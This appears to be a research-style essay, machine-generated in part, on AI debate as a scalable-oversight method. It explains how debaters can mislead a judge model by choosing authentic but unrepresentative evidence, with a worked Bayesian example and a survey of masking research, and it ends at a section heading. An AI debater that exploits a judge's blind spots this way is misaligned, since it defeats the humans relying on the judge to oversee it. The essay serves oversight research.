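# Distribution shift between how debate judges are trained and how debaters select evidence

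## Judges that see only part of the evidence

Debate is a proposed way to oversee AI systems that know more than whoever checks them. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method and allowed for questions about material too large to show to anyone, such as a ten-billion-pixel image or the whole internet. In such a debate, the judge sees only the small parts that the debaters reveal in order to win.

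A judge model has to learn from examples, and the easiest examples to produce show it a random selection of the evidence. In a debate, the debaters choose evidence deliberately, so the judge sees a different mix from the one it was trained on. This difference leads the judge to make mistakes, and a debater that finds them can use them to win.

### Why anyone would want a weak judge

Developers tune most AI assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. The method depends on people recognising good outputs. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when people cannot tell true from false, the method produces systems that merely sound truthful.

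*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Scalable oversight is the search for training methods that use AI systems to help people give accurate feedback to systems more capable than they are. It rests on the hope that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Irving and his co-authors illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

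### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, after which the judge picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards the debaters for winning. After training, the system can give its answer without running a debate.

Everything hangs on the claim by Irving and colleagues that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater that makes a false statement hands its opponent an easy win, and honesty becomes the best strategy. The judge does not have to survey all the arguments that bear on the question. Each debater attacks whatever looks weakest in the other's case, so the exchange narrows to one line of dispute, ideally ending at a point simple enough for the judge to settle. (The word has another use in AI research. *Debate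 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates debate before a judge from methods in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote. Only debate before a judge matters here.)

In consultancy, the one-sided comparison to debate, a single agent makes a claim, chooses all the evidence for it, and faces no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in which the judge could question the consultant and a coin toss decided whether the consultant had to defend the right answer or the wrong one. They meant it as a worst-case version of learning from human feedback, with the dishonesty made explicit. Critics of the coin toss argue that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would never have given may argue badly, which makes debate look better by comparison. In open consultancy the consultant picks its own answer, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward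 Stronger Models* treats that as the cleaner baseline. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something structured like a consultancy.

The theoretical case for adding an opponent comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs. Write $H$ for a fast procedure that stands in for the judge and returns yes or no. A consultant answering question $q$ looks for some piece of evidence $x$ that the judge accepts, so the questions it can settle have the form

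$$\exists x \; H(q, x).$$

With an opponent who may reply with any $y$, the form becomes

$$\exists x \; \forall y \; H(q, x, y),$$

and a claim now stands only if some evidence for it survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another layer. Irving and colleagues prove that with polynomially many turns and perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Complexity theorists believe that class to be far larger than anything such a judge could handle alone.

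The comparison with the theorem is an analogy, and one reason to be cautious about it concerns evidence selection. The theorem lets the mathematician choose $H$ to suit the problem, so $H$ is right about whatever reaches it at the end. A judge that learned from examples isn't guaranteed to be. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a study of debates over small images, adds that the argument needs a judge that in some sense accounts for an adversary having chosen the evidence. If the judge treats the evidence as a random sample, the debate is a different game from the one in the theorem.

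### What the judge receives

A debater can have advantages over a judge besides seeing more evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that future systems will also outperform people at mathematics, coding and logical reasoning, and that experiments that only withhold a text from the judge miss this. However, withholding a text lets experimenters control exactly how much more the debater knows, whereas they cannot easily control a gap in reasoning.

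A trial gives a familiar version of the set-up. Suppose that a jury must decide whether a factory was well run. The archive holds 200 inspection reports, and both lawyers have read them all. Court time allows six exhibits, three from each side, and a juror sees nothing else. (OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the method, likewise compares debaters to expert witnesses before a jury.)

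The mask is the record of which parts of the input are shown and which are hidden. For the archive it is a list of 200 entries, with a 1 beside each of the six exhibits and a 0 beside every other report. In symbols, the whole input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and the mask is $m = (m_1, \dots, m_n)$, where each $m_i$ is 0 or 1. The partial view is what the judge receives, namely the mask together with the revealed parts:

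$$v = \big(m,\; m \odot x\big),$$

where $m \odot x$ keeps $x_i$ wherever $m_i = 1$ and puts a zero everywhere else. The mask has to be in there. Without it the judge could not, in general, tell a hidden part from a revealed part whose value happens to be zero. In the pixel debate of 2018, Irving and colleagues gave their judge both pieces, the mask as one input and the values of the revealed pixels as another.

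The selection rule is the procedure that decides which parts to show. It is written $q(m \mid x)$, the probability of each mask given the whole input. If a clerk draws six report numbers from a hat, the choice doesn't depend on what the reports contain, and the rule reduces to $q(m)$. A judge trained on partial views chosen this way is a random-view judge. A lawyer's rule, by contrast, depends on the contents of all the reports, including the 194 that the juror never reads. It also depends on the juror, since a good lawyer picks reports that will persuade the jurors in that trial.

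There are about 82 billion ways to pick six reports out of 200. Even in the much smaller setting of *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, where agents uncover 4 of each image's 36 cells, they can choose from 58,905 possible masks.

### How true evidence misleads

Debate over hidden material works only if the debaters cannot forge what they reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where two debaters can argue endlessly about heads or tails if nobody uncovers the coin. Experimenters therefore build in a guarantee that revealed evidence is authentic. In the text debates of Michael and colleagues, for instance, the judge's screen highlights any passage a debater quotes word for word from the source.

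Such a guarantee covers each exhibit separately, but not the impression the exhibits make together. If 60 of the factory's 200 reports record a fault and the clerk draws six from the hat, all six will be clean only about one time in nine. If the factory's lawyer chooses all six exhibits, as a consultant does, he can produce six clean reports every time without altering a word. A juror who reads them as though they were drawn from the hat will think much too highly of the factory. A debater can do something similar on a smaller scale within a text, by quoting a sentence exactly and leaving out the next one, which retracts it.

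Economists have studied this situation for decades, under the assumption that interested parties can conceal information but cannot lie. A juror who knows that the lawyer had 200 reports to choose from can treat every missing one as bad news. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed, both about the relevant facts and about what the parties want, may not need the parties to compete. For a naive or ill-informed decision maker, competition is generally not enough. But they also found that if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication. Debate relies on this exception, since the debaters are playing a zero-sum game and their interests are completely opposed.

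However, adding a second party with the opposite bias can leave the decision maker worse off when revealing evidence is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models parties who may or may not hold evidence, so silence can mean either concealment or ignorance. A party that expects its rival to disclose has less reason to reveal its own evidence, because it expects the rival's evidence to pull the decision maker's belief part of the way back. A cap on the number of exhibits differs from a cost per exhibit, so the result does not apply directly to debate.

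Chosen evidence is not always worse than random evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a new treatment that the healthiest patients take. Good outcomes become more likely, but each one is weaker evidence that the treatment works. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, these effects together can leave the decision maker better or worse off, depending on the shape of the distribution behind the data. The harm comes from mistaking one kind of evidence for the other. A juror who knew how the lawyers chose might well learn more from six chosen reports than from six random ones.

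### Two distribution shifts

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. What the model learned in training may not work on the new inputs. Debate with hidden evidence can involve two such shifts, which are easy to confuse.

The masking shift occurs when a judge trained on whole inputs is given masked ones. The judge is like a juror who learned to assess factories by reading complete archives and now gets six sheets of paper and 194 blanks. The juror has never seen a file like this, and the blanks themselves may distort the verdict. The usual remedy is to train the judge on masked inputs.

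The selection shift is the move from randomly masked inputs to deliberately masked ones. The numbers of exhibits and blanks stay the same, and only the selection rule changes, from $q(m)$ to $q(m \mid x)$. This shift is harder to spot because six clean reports could also have come out of the hat, so the partial view contains nothing unusual for a filter to catch. The shift changes how often such a view appears when the factory is badly run, from seldom under a random draw to routinely when the factory's lawyer chooses the reports.

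Training a judge on random masks corrects the masking shift but not the selection shift. It gets the judge used to gaps, but it also teaches the judge to assume that the contents of the hidden parts had no influence on what was hidden, and a debater violates that assumption. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), which needed a robust judge for handwritten digits, therefore trained a small network both on randomly masked images and against extra pixels picked to lower the probability it gave to the correct digit.

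A language model used as a judge probably faces more than these two shifts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the usual fine-tuning favours answering questions directly, since that is mostly how models are tested and used, and that judging a debate well is further from what the models have practised. OpenAI listed distributional shift among the problems that debate does not try to address and left it to other techniques. That is reasonable for shifts that come from outside the debate, such as a new topic or a new kind of user. It suits the selection shift poorly, because the debaters cause that shift by playing the game well.

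How much debaters can mislead a judge by selecting evidence depends on whether the judge keeps training. A frozen judge receives no updates while the debaters optimise against it, so a debater that finds a misleading selection can keep using it. An on-policy judge trains on the partial views that debaters choose against its current version. Each update changes which selections work best, so the debaters choose differently, and the judge then trains on the new choices.

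On-policy training, the apparent natural remedy for the selection shift, requires someone to supply the right answer for the case at hand at every update. Irving and colleagues kept their judge frozen for this reason. They argued that training the judge and agents together would assume knowledge of the truth at the time of the game, when debate is supposed to work without it.

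## Why masked inputs mislead a classifier

The masking shift is easier to study than the selection shift because it occurs whenever someone hides part of an input, with or without a debate. Most of what researchers know about it comes from attempts to explain image classifiers. A classifier given a partly hidden photograph is much like a judge with a partial view, except that no debater is choosing what it sees in order to win.

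### The deletion test

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", an attribution method gives every pixel a score, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings).

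Nobody knows which pixels the classifier relied on, so researchers can't settle such disagreements by checking the heatmaps directly. The deletion test checks them indirectly. The tester removes the pixels that a method ranks highest and records how fast the classifier's performance falls. If those pixels mattered, performance should fall faster than when the tester removes pixels at random.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, set out a general version of the test. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and overwrote the regions with random values, starting with the highest-ranked. Write $f(x^{(k)})$ for the classifier's score for its original answer after $k$ regions have gone. A heatmap's mark is the average drop over the first $L$ steps,

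$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\Big),$$

averaged again over all images. Samek and his co-authors deleted 100 regions, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. They left the classifiers themselves unchanged.

In one of their results, a gradient-based method beat random deletion, at least over the first regions deleted, on photographs from the collection that the classifier had trained on. With the same classifier, the method did worse than random deletion on photographs from a different collection. They attributed this to the second collection being outside what the classifier had learned to handle.

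Deletion pushes every image outside the range of the training data. A photograph with a hundred squares of random colour in it resembles nothing in the training set. The classifier may fail on it because the important pixels are gone or because it was not trained on such pictures, and the deletion test can't distinguish between these causes.

### Remove and Retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these explanations by letting a new classifier get used to the deletions. Their procedure, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), goes like this:

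1. Train a classifier on ordinary images, then use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every image, in both the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the channel mean, which is the average value of the red, green or blue channel.
3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
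4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.
5. Do the same for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector, neither of which uses any information about the classifier.

Deleting the inputs that a good attribution method ranks as most important should leave the new classifier with less useful information than deleting inputs at random. The experiments used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on three photograph collections and required 540 altered datasets.

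On clean images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the classifier was right 76.68% of the time. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels without retraining it, accuracy fell to 0.5%, not far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. After retraining on images with the same proportion of pixels randomly replaced, accuracy was 63.53%, so much of the useful information was still there. Retraining recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost, which leaves about 13 for the missing pixels themselves. This split is rough, since the new classifier may have learned to use clues that the old one ignored.

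So much information survives masking because neighbouring pixels tend to repeat each other. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, add that ROAR either removes a pixel completely or leaves it intact, so a retrained classifier can rely on a few untouched pixels. They consider this a defect in a test meant to compare attribution methods, but it is more encouraging for debate, where the judge has to work from a small number of intact pieces.

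### A worst-case ranking that passes the test

Hooker and colleagues also built an artificial dataset in which they knew which features mattered. Each example has 16 features, and feature $i$ is

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon_i}{10}.$$

The correct answer is yes if $z$ is positive and no otherwise. The term $\eta$ is noise that all 16 features share, $\epsilon_i$ is noise private to each feature, and $a_i$ and $d_i$ are fixed numbers. Only the first four $a_i$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. Since $z$ and $\eta$ have the same spread, the division by ten makes the shared noise roughly ten times as strong as the signal even in those four.

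A linear model can still recover the answer by summing the features with weights $w_i$ for which $\sum_i w_i d_i$ is close to zero, so the shared noise nearly cancels. The 12 features without signal help because they show how large the shared noise is.

The worst possible ranking puts those 12 features first. Deleting them leaves all the signal in place, but the old weights needed all 16 terms to cancel the noise, so accuracy drops quickly and the ranking scores well on the deletion test. A retrained model has new weights that cancel the noise across the remaining four features, so its accuracy holds until the deletions pass 75% and reach the features that matter.

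A judge trained only on whole inputs can fail in the same way. It has learned how pieces of evidence offset one another, so masking some of them can make it judge wrongly even when the decisive pieces are visible.

### What retraining changes

When Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on real attribution methods, three basic methods did worse than random deletion on every dataset and at every deletion level. All three had appeared to work when the classifier was not retrained. Two methods that combine 15 noisy estimates beat random deletion by a wide margin.

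This verdict on the basic methods is still disputed. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) reproduced the worse-than-random result but attributed it to the test. They argue that the test can mislead when two classes share a feature. Suppose a certain kind of fur appears on both cats and dogs but is stronger evidence for "cat". ROAR deletes the fur from cat pictures, where it ranks high, but leaves it in dog pictures, where it ranks low because it counts against the answer "dog". The fur now appears only in dog pictures, so the retrained classifier learns that it means "dog". Accuracy stays high, and the attribution method scores badly, perhaps undeservedly.

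Cai and his co-authors prefer to keep the top-ranked pixels, delete the rest, and retrain only the classifier's final layer. In this test, integrated gradients, one of the three basic methods, ranked first among the methods compared on three small datasets, but it did no better than random on a transformer trained on ImageNet.

Nobody knows which features of real images are truly important. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) call this a key shortcoming of ROAR, so they built images with a digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves, which suggests that ROAR was at least partly right about gradients. These results don't affect the figures for random deletion, which don't depend on any attribution method.

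A more basic objection is that a retrained model is no longer the model being explained. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the deleted pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) take the objection further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a particular trained model, the replacement of features is enough to explain why the output changed, and that asking what the output would have been if such inputs had been familiar is a question about a different model.

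The objection has less force for debate, because the aim is a judge that works and nobody needs to preserve the earlier one. However, results from a retrained judge are not evidence about the judge it replaced.

### Missingness bias

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that masking parts of an input, which makes it unfamiliar to a classifier, biases the classifier's errors toward particular classes rather than spreading them evenly. They named this effect missingness bias.

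The researchers removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a few at a time, from 10,000 ImageNet images. They compared two networks of similar size that handle missing patches differently. A ResNet-50 is convolutional, so it slides small filters across the whole picture. Every position must therefore hold some value, and the researchers coloured the missing patches black. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, labels each with its position, and processes them as a set. A set can be any size, so the researchers could leave the missing patches out.

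When the researchers removed half of each image, the ResNet's answers were concentrated in a few unrelated categories, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labeled one picture of a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. These mistakes make some sense because the network was basing its answers on the blanks, and a photograph covered in a grid of black squares does look a bit like a crossword. The transformer labeled the same picture a flatworm or a sea slug.

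By the time the researchers had removed a quarter of the image, the ResNet's new answers were largely unrelated to the picture. Its answer often changed even when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost content cannot be the main cause. The transformer's answers stayed about as evenly spread across the categories as before, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old one.

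Replacing black with the average colour, one random colour per image, or a random colour for each pixel gave much the same results, so the colour of the blanks did not cause the bias. Blurring the hidden parts reduced the bias, but a viewer could still roughly make out what was in them. When the researchers gave the transformer black patches too, it was less biased than the ResNet but more biased than when they left the patches out, so the bias depends on both the network's design and the way parts of the image are hidden.

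This bias makes explanations unreliable as well as predictions. LIME, a popular attribution method, hides different combinations of regions of an image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours for the hidden regions. For the ResNet, the regions LIME identified as important agreed across colours barely more than randomly chosen regions would have.

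They then retrained both networks with half the patches missing at random. The ResNet's predictions became much more stable as patches were removed, and the deletion test could again distinguish its LIME explanations from random ones. The transformer, which had handled missing patches well from the start, barely changed.

Hase and colleagues found that removing words from text also causes language models to make errors, even though words are easy to cut from a sentence. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the words at random from the inputs of two kinds of language model and compared five ways of doing it. The two best methods were replacing each word with a special mask symbol and making the model's attention skip it. Cutting the words out and closing the gaps lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points compared with skipping them.

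They argue that factors other than the training data must determine how a model responds to something absent from that data. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces the word with the mask symbol. The symbol was not in the training data, so the model's answer depends largely on design choices and the random numbers used to start training. Two judges trained on identical data could therefore respond differently to the same masked input.

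### The remedies and the access they need

The first kind of remedy changes what fills the gaps. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) interpolates from the surrounding pixels and adds noise. This also makes the shape of the deleted region, which can itself reveal the class, harder to detect. Its rankings of attribution methods are more consistent than ROAR's, and it needs no retraining and up to 99% less computation. Others use generative models. Park and colleagues shift the whole image against the direction that an attribution method marks as important, then use an image generator to make the result look natural. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) also regenerates the input instead of retraining the model.

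Filling masked gaps with realistic content does not always work. In the text experiments of Hase and colleagues, averaging a model's answer over plausible substitute words was regularly more than ten points worse than the best method. Another reason to avoid filling gaps in a debate is that it would show the judge material that no debater had revealed and that may be false.

Training on masked text gets the model used to visible gaps. Hase and colleagues included two copies of each text in every training batch, one intact and one with 50 to 95% of its words hidden at random, both with the same correct answer. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the method used to remove words in testing no longer made much difference. Accuracy on intact text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

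The newest approach leaves the model alone and corrects its output. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, start from a medical example in which a classifier finds a brain tumour in a scan, then answers "healthy" when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour in view. They measure the bias by comparing how often the classifier chooses each class $c$ on masked and on clean inputs:

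$$\sum_c P_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{masked}}(c)}{P_{\text{clean}}(c)}.$$

This is zero when the proportions match, and it grows as the answers drift towards some classes.

Their correction, MCal, takes the list $z$ of raw scores that the frozen classifier gives to the $m$ classes and replaces it with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ table of numbers and $b$ is a list of $m$ more. For brain scans with four possible diagnoses, that makes 20 numbers to learn. The training data are pairs consisting of a whole input and a masked version of it. Fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the corrected scores for the masked version favour the class that the classifier itself chose for the whole input. The problem is convex, so ordinary optimisation does not get stuck in a solution that is merely the best nearby.

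Sridhar and colleagues tried MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tables. It often reduced the bias more than retraining did. On one tabular dataset, MCal cut the bias measure from 0.102 to 0.00002, whereas retraining cut it to about 0.006. Retraining was better on the brain scans. Accuracy also rose at every level of masking.

These results use a separate correction for each proportion of hidden features, which favours MCal, since a single correction for all proportions typically did worse than retraining. The measure is also based only on totals, so a classifier that assigned diagnoses at random in the right proportions would get a perfect score. The accuracy results are therefore the better evidence that MCal helps with individual cases.

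The same experiments weaken the case for relying on a model's design to handle missing values. Some models have built-in support for them, as the vision transformer in effect does, but this support made the bias worse on two of the tabular datasets.

The remedies differ a good deal in what they require:

| Remedy | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Better fill-in values | Permission to send it inputs | None for interpolation; realistic examples for a generator |
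| Leaving hidden parts out | Control over how it processes inputs, and a design that tolerates gaps | None |
| Training with masks | The model's weights, and the computing power to update them | Masked inputs with correct answers |
| Calibration | Its raw score for every class | Whole inputs paired with masked versions; no correct answers |

Calibration is the most attractive option when users can reach the judge only through a company's interface, provided the interface returns scores. It also suits debates with a fixed number of exhibits, because they need only one correction. However, calibration uses the classifier's verdict on the whole input as its target. In the debates that matter most, the whole input is too large for the judge to read, so users would have to fit the calibration on smaller cases and hope it carries over.

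### What this establishes for judges

The experiments give good reason to expect that a judge trained only on whole inputs will misjudge partial views, sometimes badly, and that training on random masks corrects most of these errors with little downside. A random-view judge is trained this way from the start.

Sarpong and Commey's survey helps to say what the practice teaches. It distinguishes several meanings that "absent" can have in an attribution method. A missing feature can take a fixed stand-in value, such as black. It can take typical values drawn without regard to the rest of the input, or values that fit with what is visible. A judge that learns the correct answer $y$ from randomly masked examples moves from the first meaning towards the last. If $S$ is the set of revealed parts and $x_S$ their contents, the best it can learn to report is

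$$P(y \mid x_S),$$

the probability of each answer averaged over everything the hidden parts might contain, given what the judge can see.

That is the right target when the mask has nothing to do with the contents. Hase and colleagues, Jain and colleagues, and Sridhar and colleagues all fitted their remedies to random masks, so their results address the masking shift but don't test the selection shift. One result from Hase and colleagues suggests that selection can still strongly affect a mask-trained model. They searched for the words that would keep such a model most confident in its original answer, and on one dataset the words they found made it about 20 points more confident than the whole document had.

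## Why chosen evidence means something different from random evidence

Even a random-view judge that has learned $P(y \mid x_S)$ perfectly can give wrong probabilities in a debate, because it doesn't account for the debaters choosing which values it sees. We can calculate the size of this error in a small example.

### Three black-and-white cells

In a simple example, an image of three cells belongs to class A or class B with equal prior probability. Given the class, each cell is black independently of the others, with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. The judge sees one cell and must estimate how likely A is.

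If a clerk picks the cell at random and it is black, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.4} = 0.60.$$

Now let an advocate for A look at all three cells and show a black one whenever there is one, choosing at random if there are several. With a single advocate this is a consultancy. The judge again sees a black cell, but all it has learned is that the image contains at least one. That is true of $1-0.4^3 = 0.936$ of A images and $1-0.6^3 = 0.784$ of B images, so the correct figure is

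$$\frac{0.936}{0.936+0.784} = 0.544.$$

The cell is black, but it now gives A less than half the support it did before. With ten cells, the probability of A falls to about 0.50, because almost every image of either class has at least one black cell. A random-view judge assigns A a probability of 0.60 in all of these cases.

A white cell also means something different when the advocate chooses it. The advocate shows one only when there is nothing better, so all three cells must be white. The probability of A is then 0.229, while the random-view judge reports 0.40. Averaged over many images, that judge gives A a probability of 0.572, although only half the images belong to A.

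With equal priors, a judge that treats chosen evidence as random still picks the same class as a correct judge, but with the wrong confidence. It picks the wrong class when its other knowledge slightly favors the class the advocate is arguing against. For example, if the prior for A is 0.45 and A's advocate shows a black cell, this judge raises its probability for A to 0.551 and picks A. The correct probability is 0.494, which slightly favors the other class.

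### Two conditional probabilities

In $P(y \mid x_S)$, $x_S$ means only that the cells in $S$ have these values. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that an ideal random-view judge learns exactly this probability. The masks are independent of the input and the answer, so training amounts to a separate prediction problem for each mask, and the best prediction for each is the true conditional probability.

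A debate calls for a different quantity, $P(y \mid x_S, S)$, where the extra $S$ stands for the fact that the selection rule $q$ picked these cells and no others. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$\frac{P(A \mid x_S, S)}{P(B \mid x_S, S)} \;=\; \frac{P(A \mid x_S)}{P(B \mid x_S)} \;\times\; \frac{P(S \mid x_S, A)}{P(S \mid x_S, B)}.$$

The first ratio on the right is what the random-view judge knows. The last one is the correction for selection, and it compares how often the rule would pick these cells under each answer, given their values. To compute it, average the rule over everything the hidden cells $x_H$ might contain:

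$$P(S \mid x_S, y) = \sum_{x_H} q(S \mid x_S, x_H)\, P(x_H \mid x_S, y).$$

In the three-cell example, the advocate shows a given black cell with probability 0.52 under A and 0.653 under B. The probability is lower under A because the advocate tends to have more black cells to choose from. Seeing a black cell at random would give odds of 1.5 in favor of A. Multiplying these odds by $0.52/0.653$ reduces them to about 1.19, which corresponds to the probability of 0.544 found above.

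### When selection is harmless

The two probabilities agree when the correction equals one, which happens when the rule is equally likely to pick these cells whichever answer is true. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use a rule that ignores the answer and any values still hidden. The rule may use values it has already revealed. Suppose a clerk uncovers cell 1, then cell 2 if cell 1 was black or cell 3 if it was white. The clerk's choice depends only on a value that the judge can also see, so $P(y \mid x_S)$ is still correct. Likewise, a judge that requests each exhibit based only on the exhibits so far needs no correction.

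This guarantee is a little stronger than necessary. A rule could harmlessly depend on a hidden detail that is irrelevant to the answer, such as the paper a report is printed on.

Statisticians have studied this condition since Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. For Bayesian inference, he required two conditions. First, the data must be "missing at random", which means that, given the observed values, the probability of this pattern of gaps is the same whatever the missing values are. Second, the parameter that governs the gaps must be distinct from the one the analyst wants to infer. In a debate, the unknown parameter is the answer $y$. Missing at random then rules out selection that depends on hidden cells, and distinctness rules out selection that depends directly on the answer. A clerk who uncovered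 cell 1 of every A image and cell 2 of every B image would violate distinctness without looking at any cell. Rubin showed that these are the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always gives correct inferences.

A stricter condition, "missing completely at random", requires the gaps to be unrelated to the data. Random masks satisfy it, so a random-view judge trains under this condition. The judge would still be right under Rubin's weaker condition, but debaters' choice of evidence usually satisfies neither.

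Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, point out that the term is used in two senses in the literature. In the "realised" sense, the condition has to hold only for the gaps and values that actually occurred, while in the "everywhere" sense it has to hold for all that could have occurred. Suppose A's advocate always shows the leftmost black cell. If that is cell 1, the choice did not depend on cells 2 and 3, so the condition holds for this view and 0.60 is correct. If it is cell 2, cell 1 must be white, and the correct figure is 0.50. If it is cell 3, both others are white and the figure is 0.40, so a black cell offered in support of A is evidence for B. A judge needs the condition to hold everywhere because it can't choose which views it will receive. It also needs to know how the advocate breaks ties, which a debater has no reason to disclose.

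Grünwald and Halpern argue in *Updating Probabilities* that the condition rarely holds outside special settings. One of their examples is the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks door 1 of three and the host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. The host never opens the door with the car, so his choice depends on where the car is. If he picks at random when both of the other doors hide goats, the chance that the car is behind door 2 is 2/3. A simpler calculation, which uses only the fact that the car is not behind door 3, gives doors 1 and 2 equal chances. Their analysis implies that no rule the host might follow could make this simpler calculation correct for both of the doors he might open.

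They also prove that the condition is guaranteed, whatever the probabilities, only if the possible observations never overlap. In a debate they overlap heavily, because an image with several black cells could produce several different views. The problem remains even if the selector is neutral. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone rolls a die and reports either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}, tossing a fair coin when both are true. After the first report, the probability of a 3 is 1/6, although it seems to be 1/4, because a 3 leads to that report only half the time and a 1 always does. The paper also develops update rules for cases where nobody knows how the selector chooses.

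A judge also cannot tell from the views alone whether selection was harmless. Grünwald and Halpern cite a theorem by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, for any distribution of observations, some combination of world and harmless selection rule would have produced it. The judge therefore needs outside knowledge. If it knew that half of all cells are black, for instance, it would soon notice that an advocate who showed black 86% of the time was choosing cells by color.

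### Adding an opponent

A second advocate now argues for B and shows a white cell whenever there is one. Each advocate reveals one cell, and they can't both reveal the same cell. The table compares an ideal random-view judge with one that knows the advocates' rules.

| What the judge sees | Random-view judge's probability of A | Correct probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| One random cell, black | 0.60 | 0.60 |
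| One cell from A's advocate, black | 0.60 | 0.544 |
| One cell from A's advocate, white | 0.40 | 0.229 |
| One cell from each advocate, one black and one white | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One cell from each advocate, both black | 0.692 | 0.771 |
| One cell from each advocate, both white | 0.308 | 0.229 |

Even the random-view judge is right when it sees one black and one white cell, because its mistakes about A's and B's exhibits cancel out. This is a small example of how people hope debate will work, with the judge reaching the right answer without needing to know how the advocates chose their evidence.

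However, the judge can do no better than a coin toss in that case, and 72% of the images in each class contain both colours. The judge picks the right class 57.6% of the time, exactly as often as it did with A's advocate alone, so adding an opponent removed the bias without adding information. Two cells drawn at random would give 60%, and all three cells would give 64.8%. The gaps are wider with ten cells, where accuracy is about 50% for the debate, 60% for two random cells and 73% for the whole image.

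The example is unfavorable to debate because every black cell is equally strong evidence. If some cells were stronger than others, the judge could at least compare each side's best. The cancellation also depends on symmetry between the two sides. If A's advocate could show two cells and B's only one, the random-view judge would overrate A again.

### Three sources of error

The judge in these calculations knows $P(y \mid x_S)$ exactly, so its only error is ignoring the selection rule. A trained judge has two further problems. All three look similar in an experiment, because in each case the debater wins with a view that should not have persuaded anybody.

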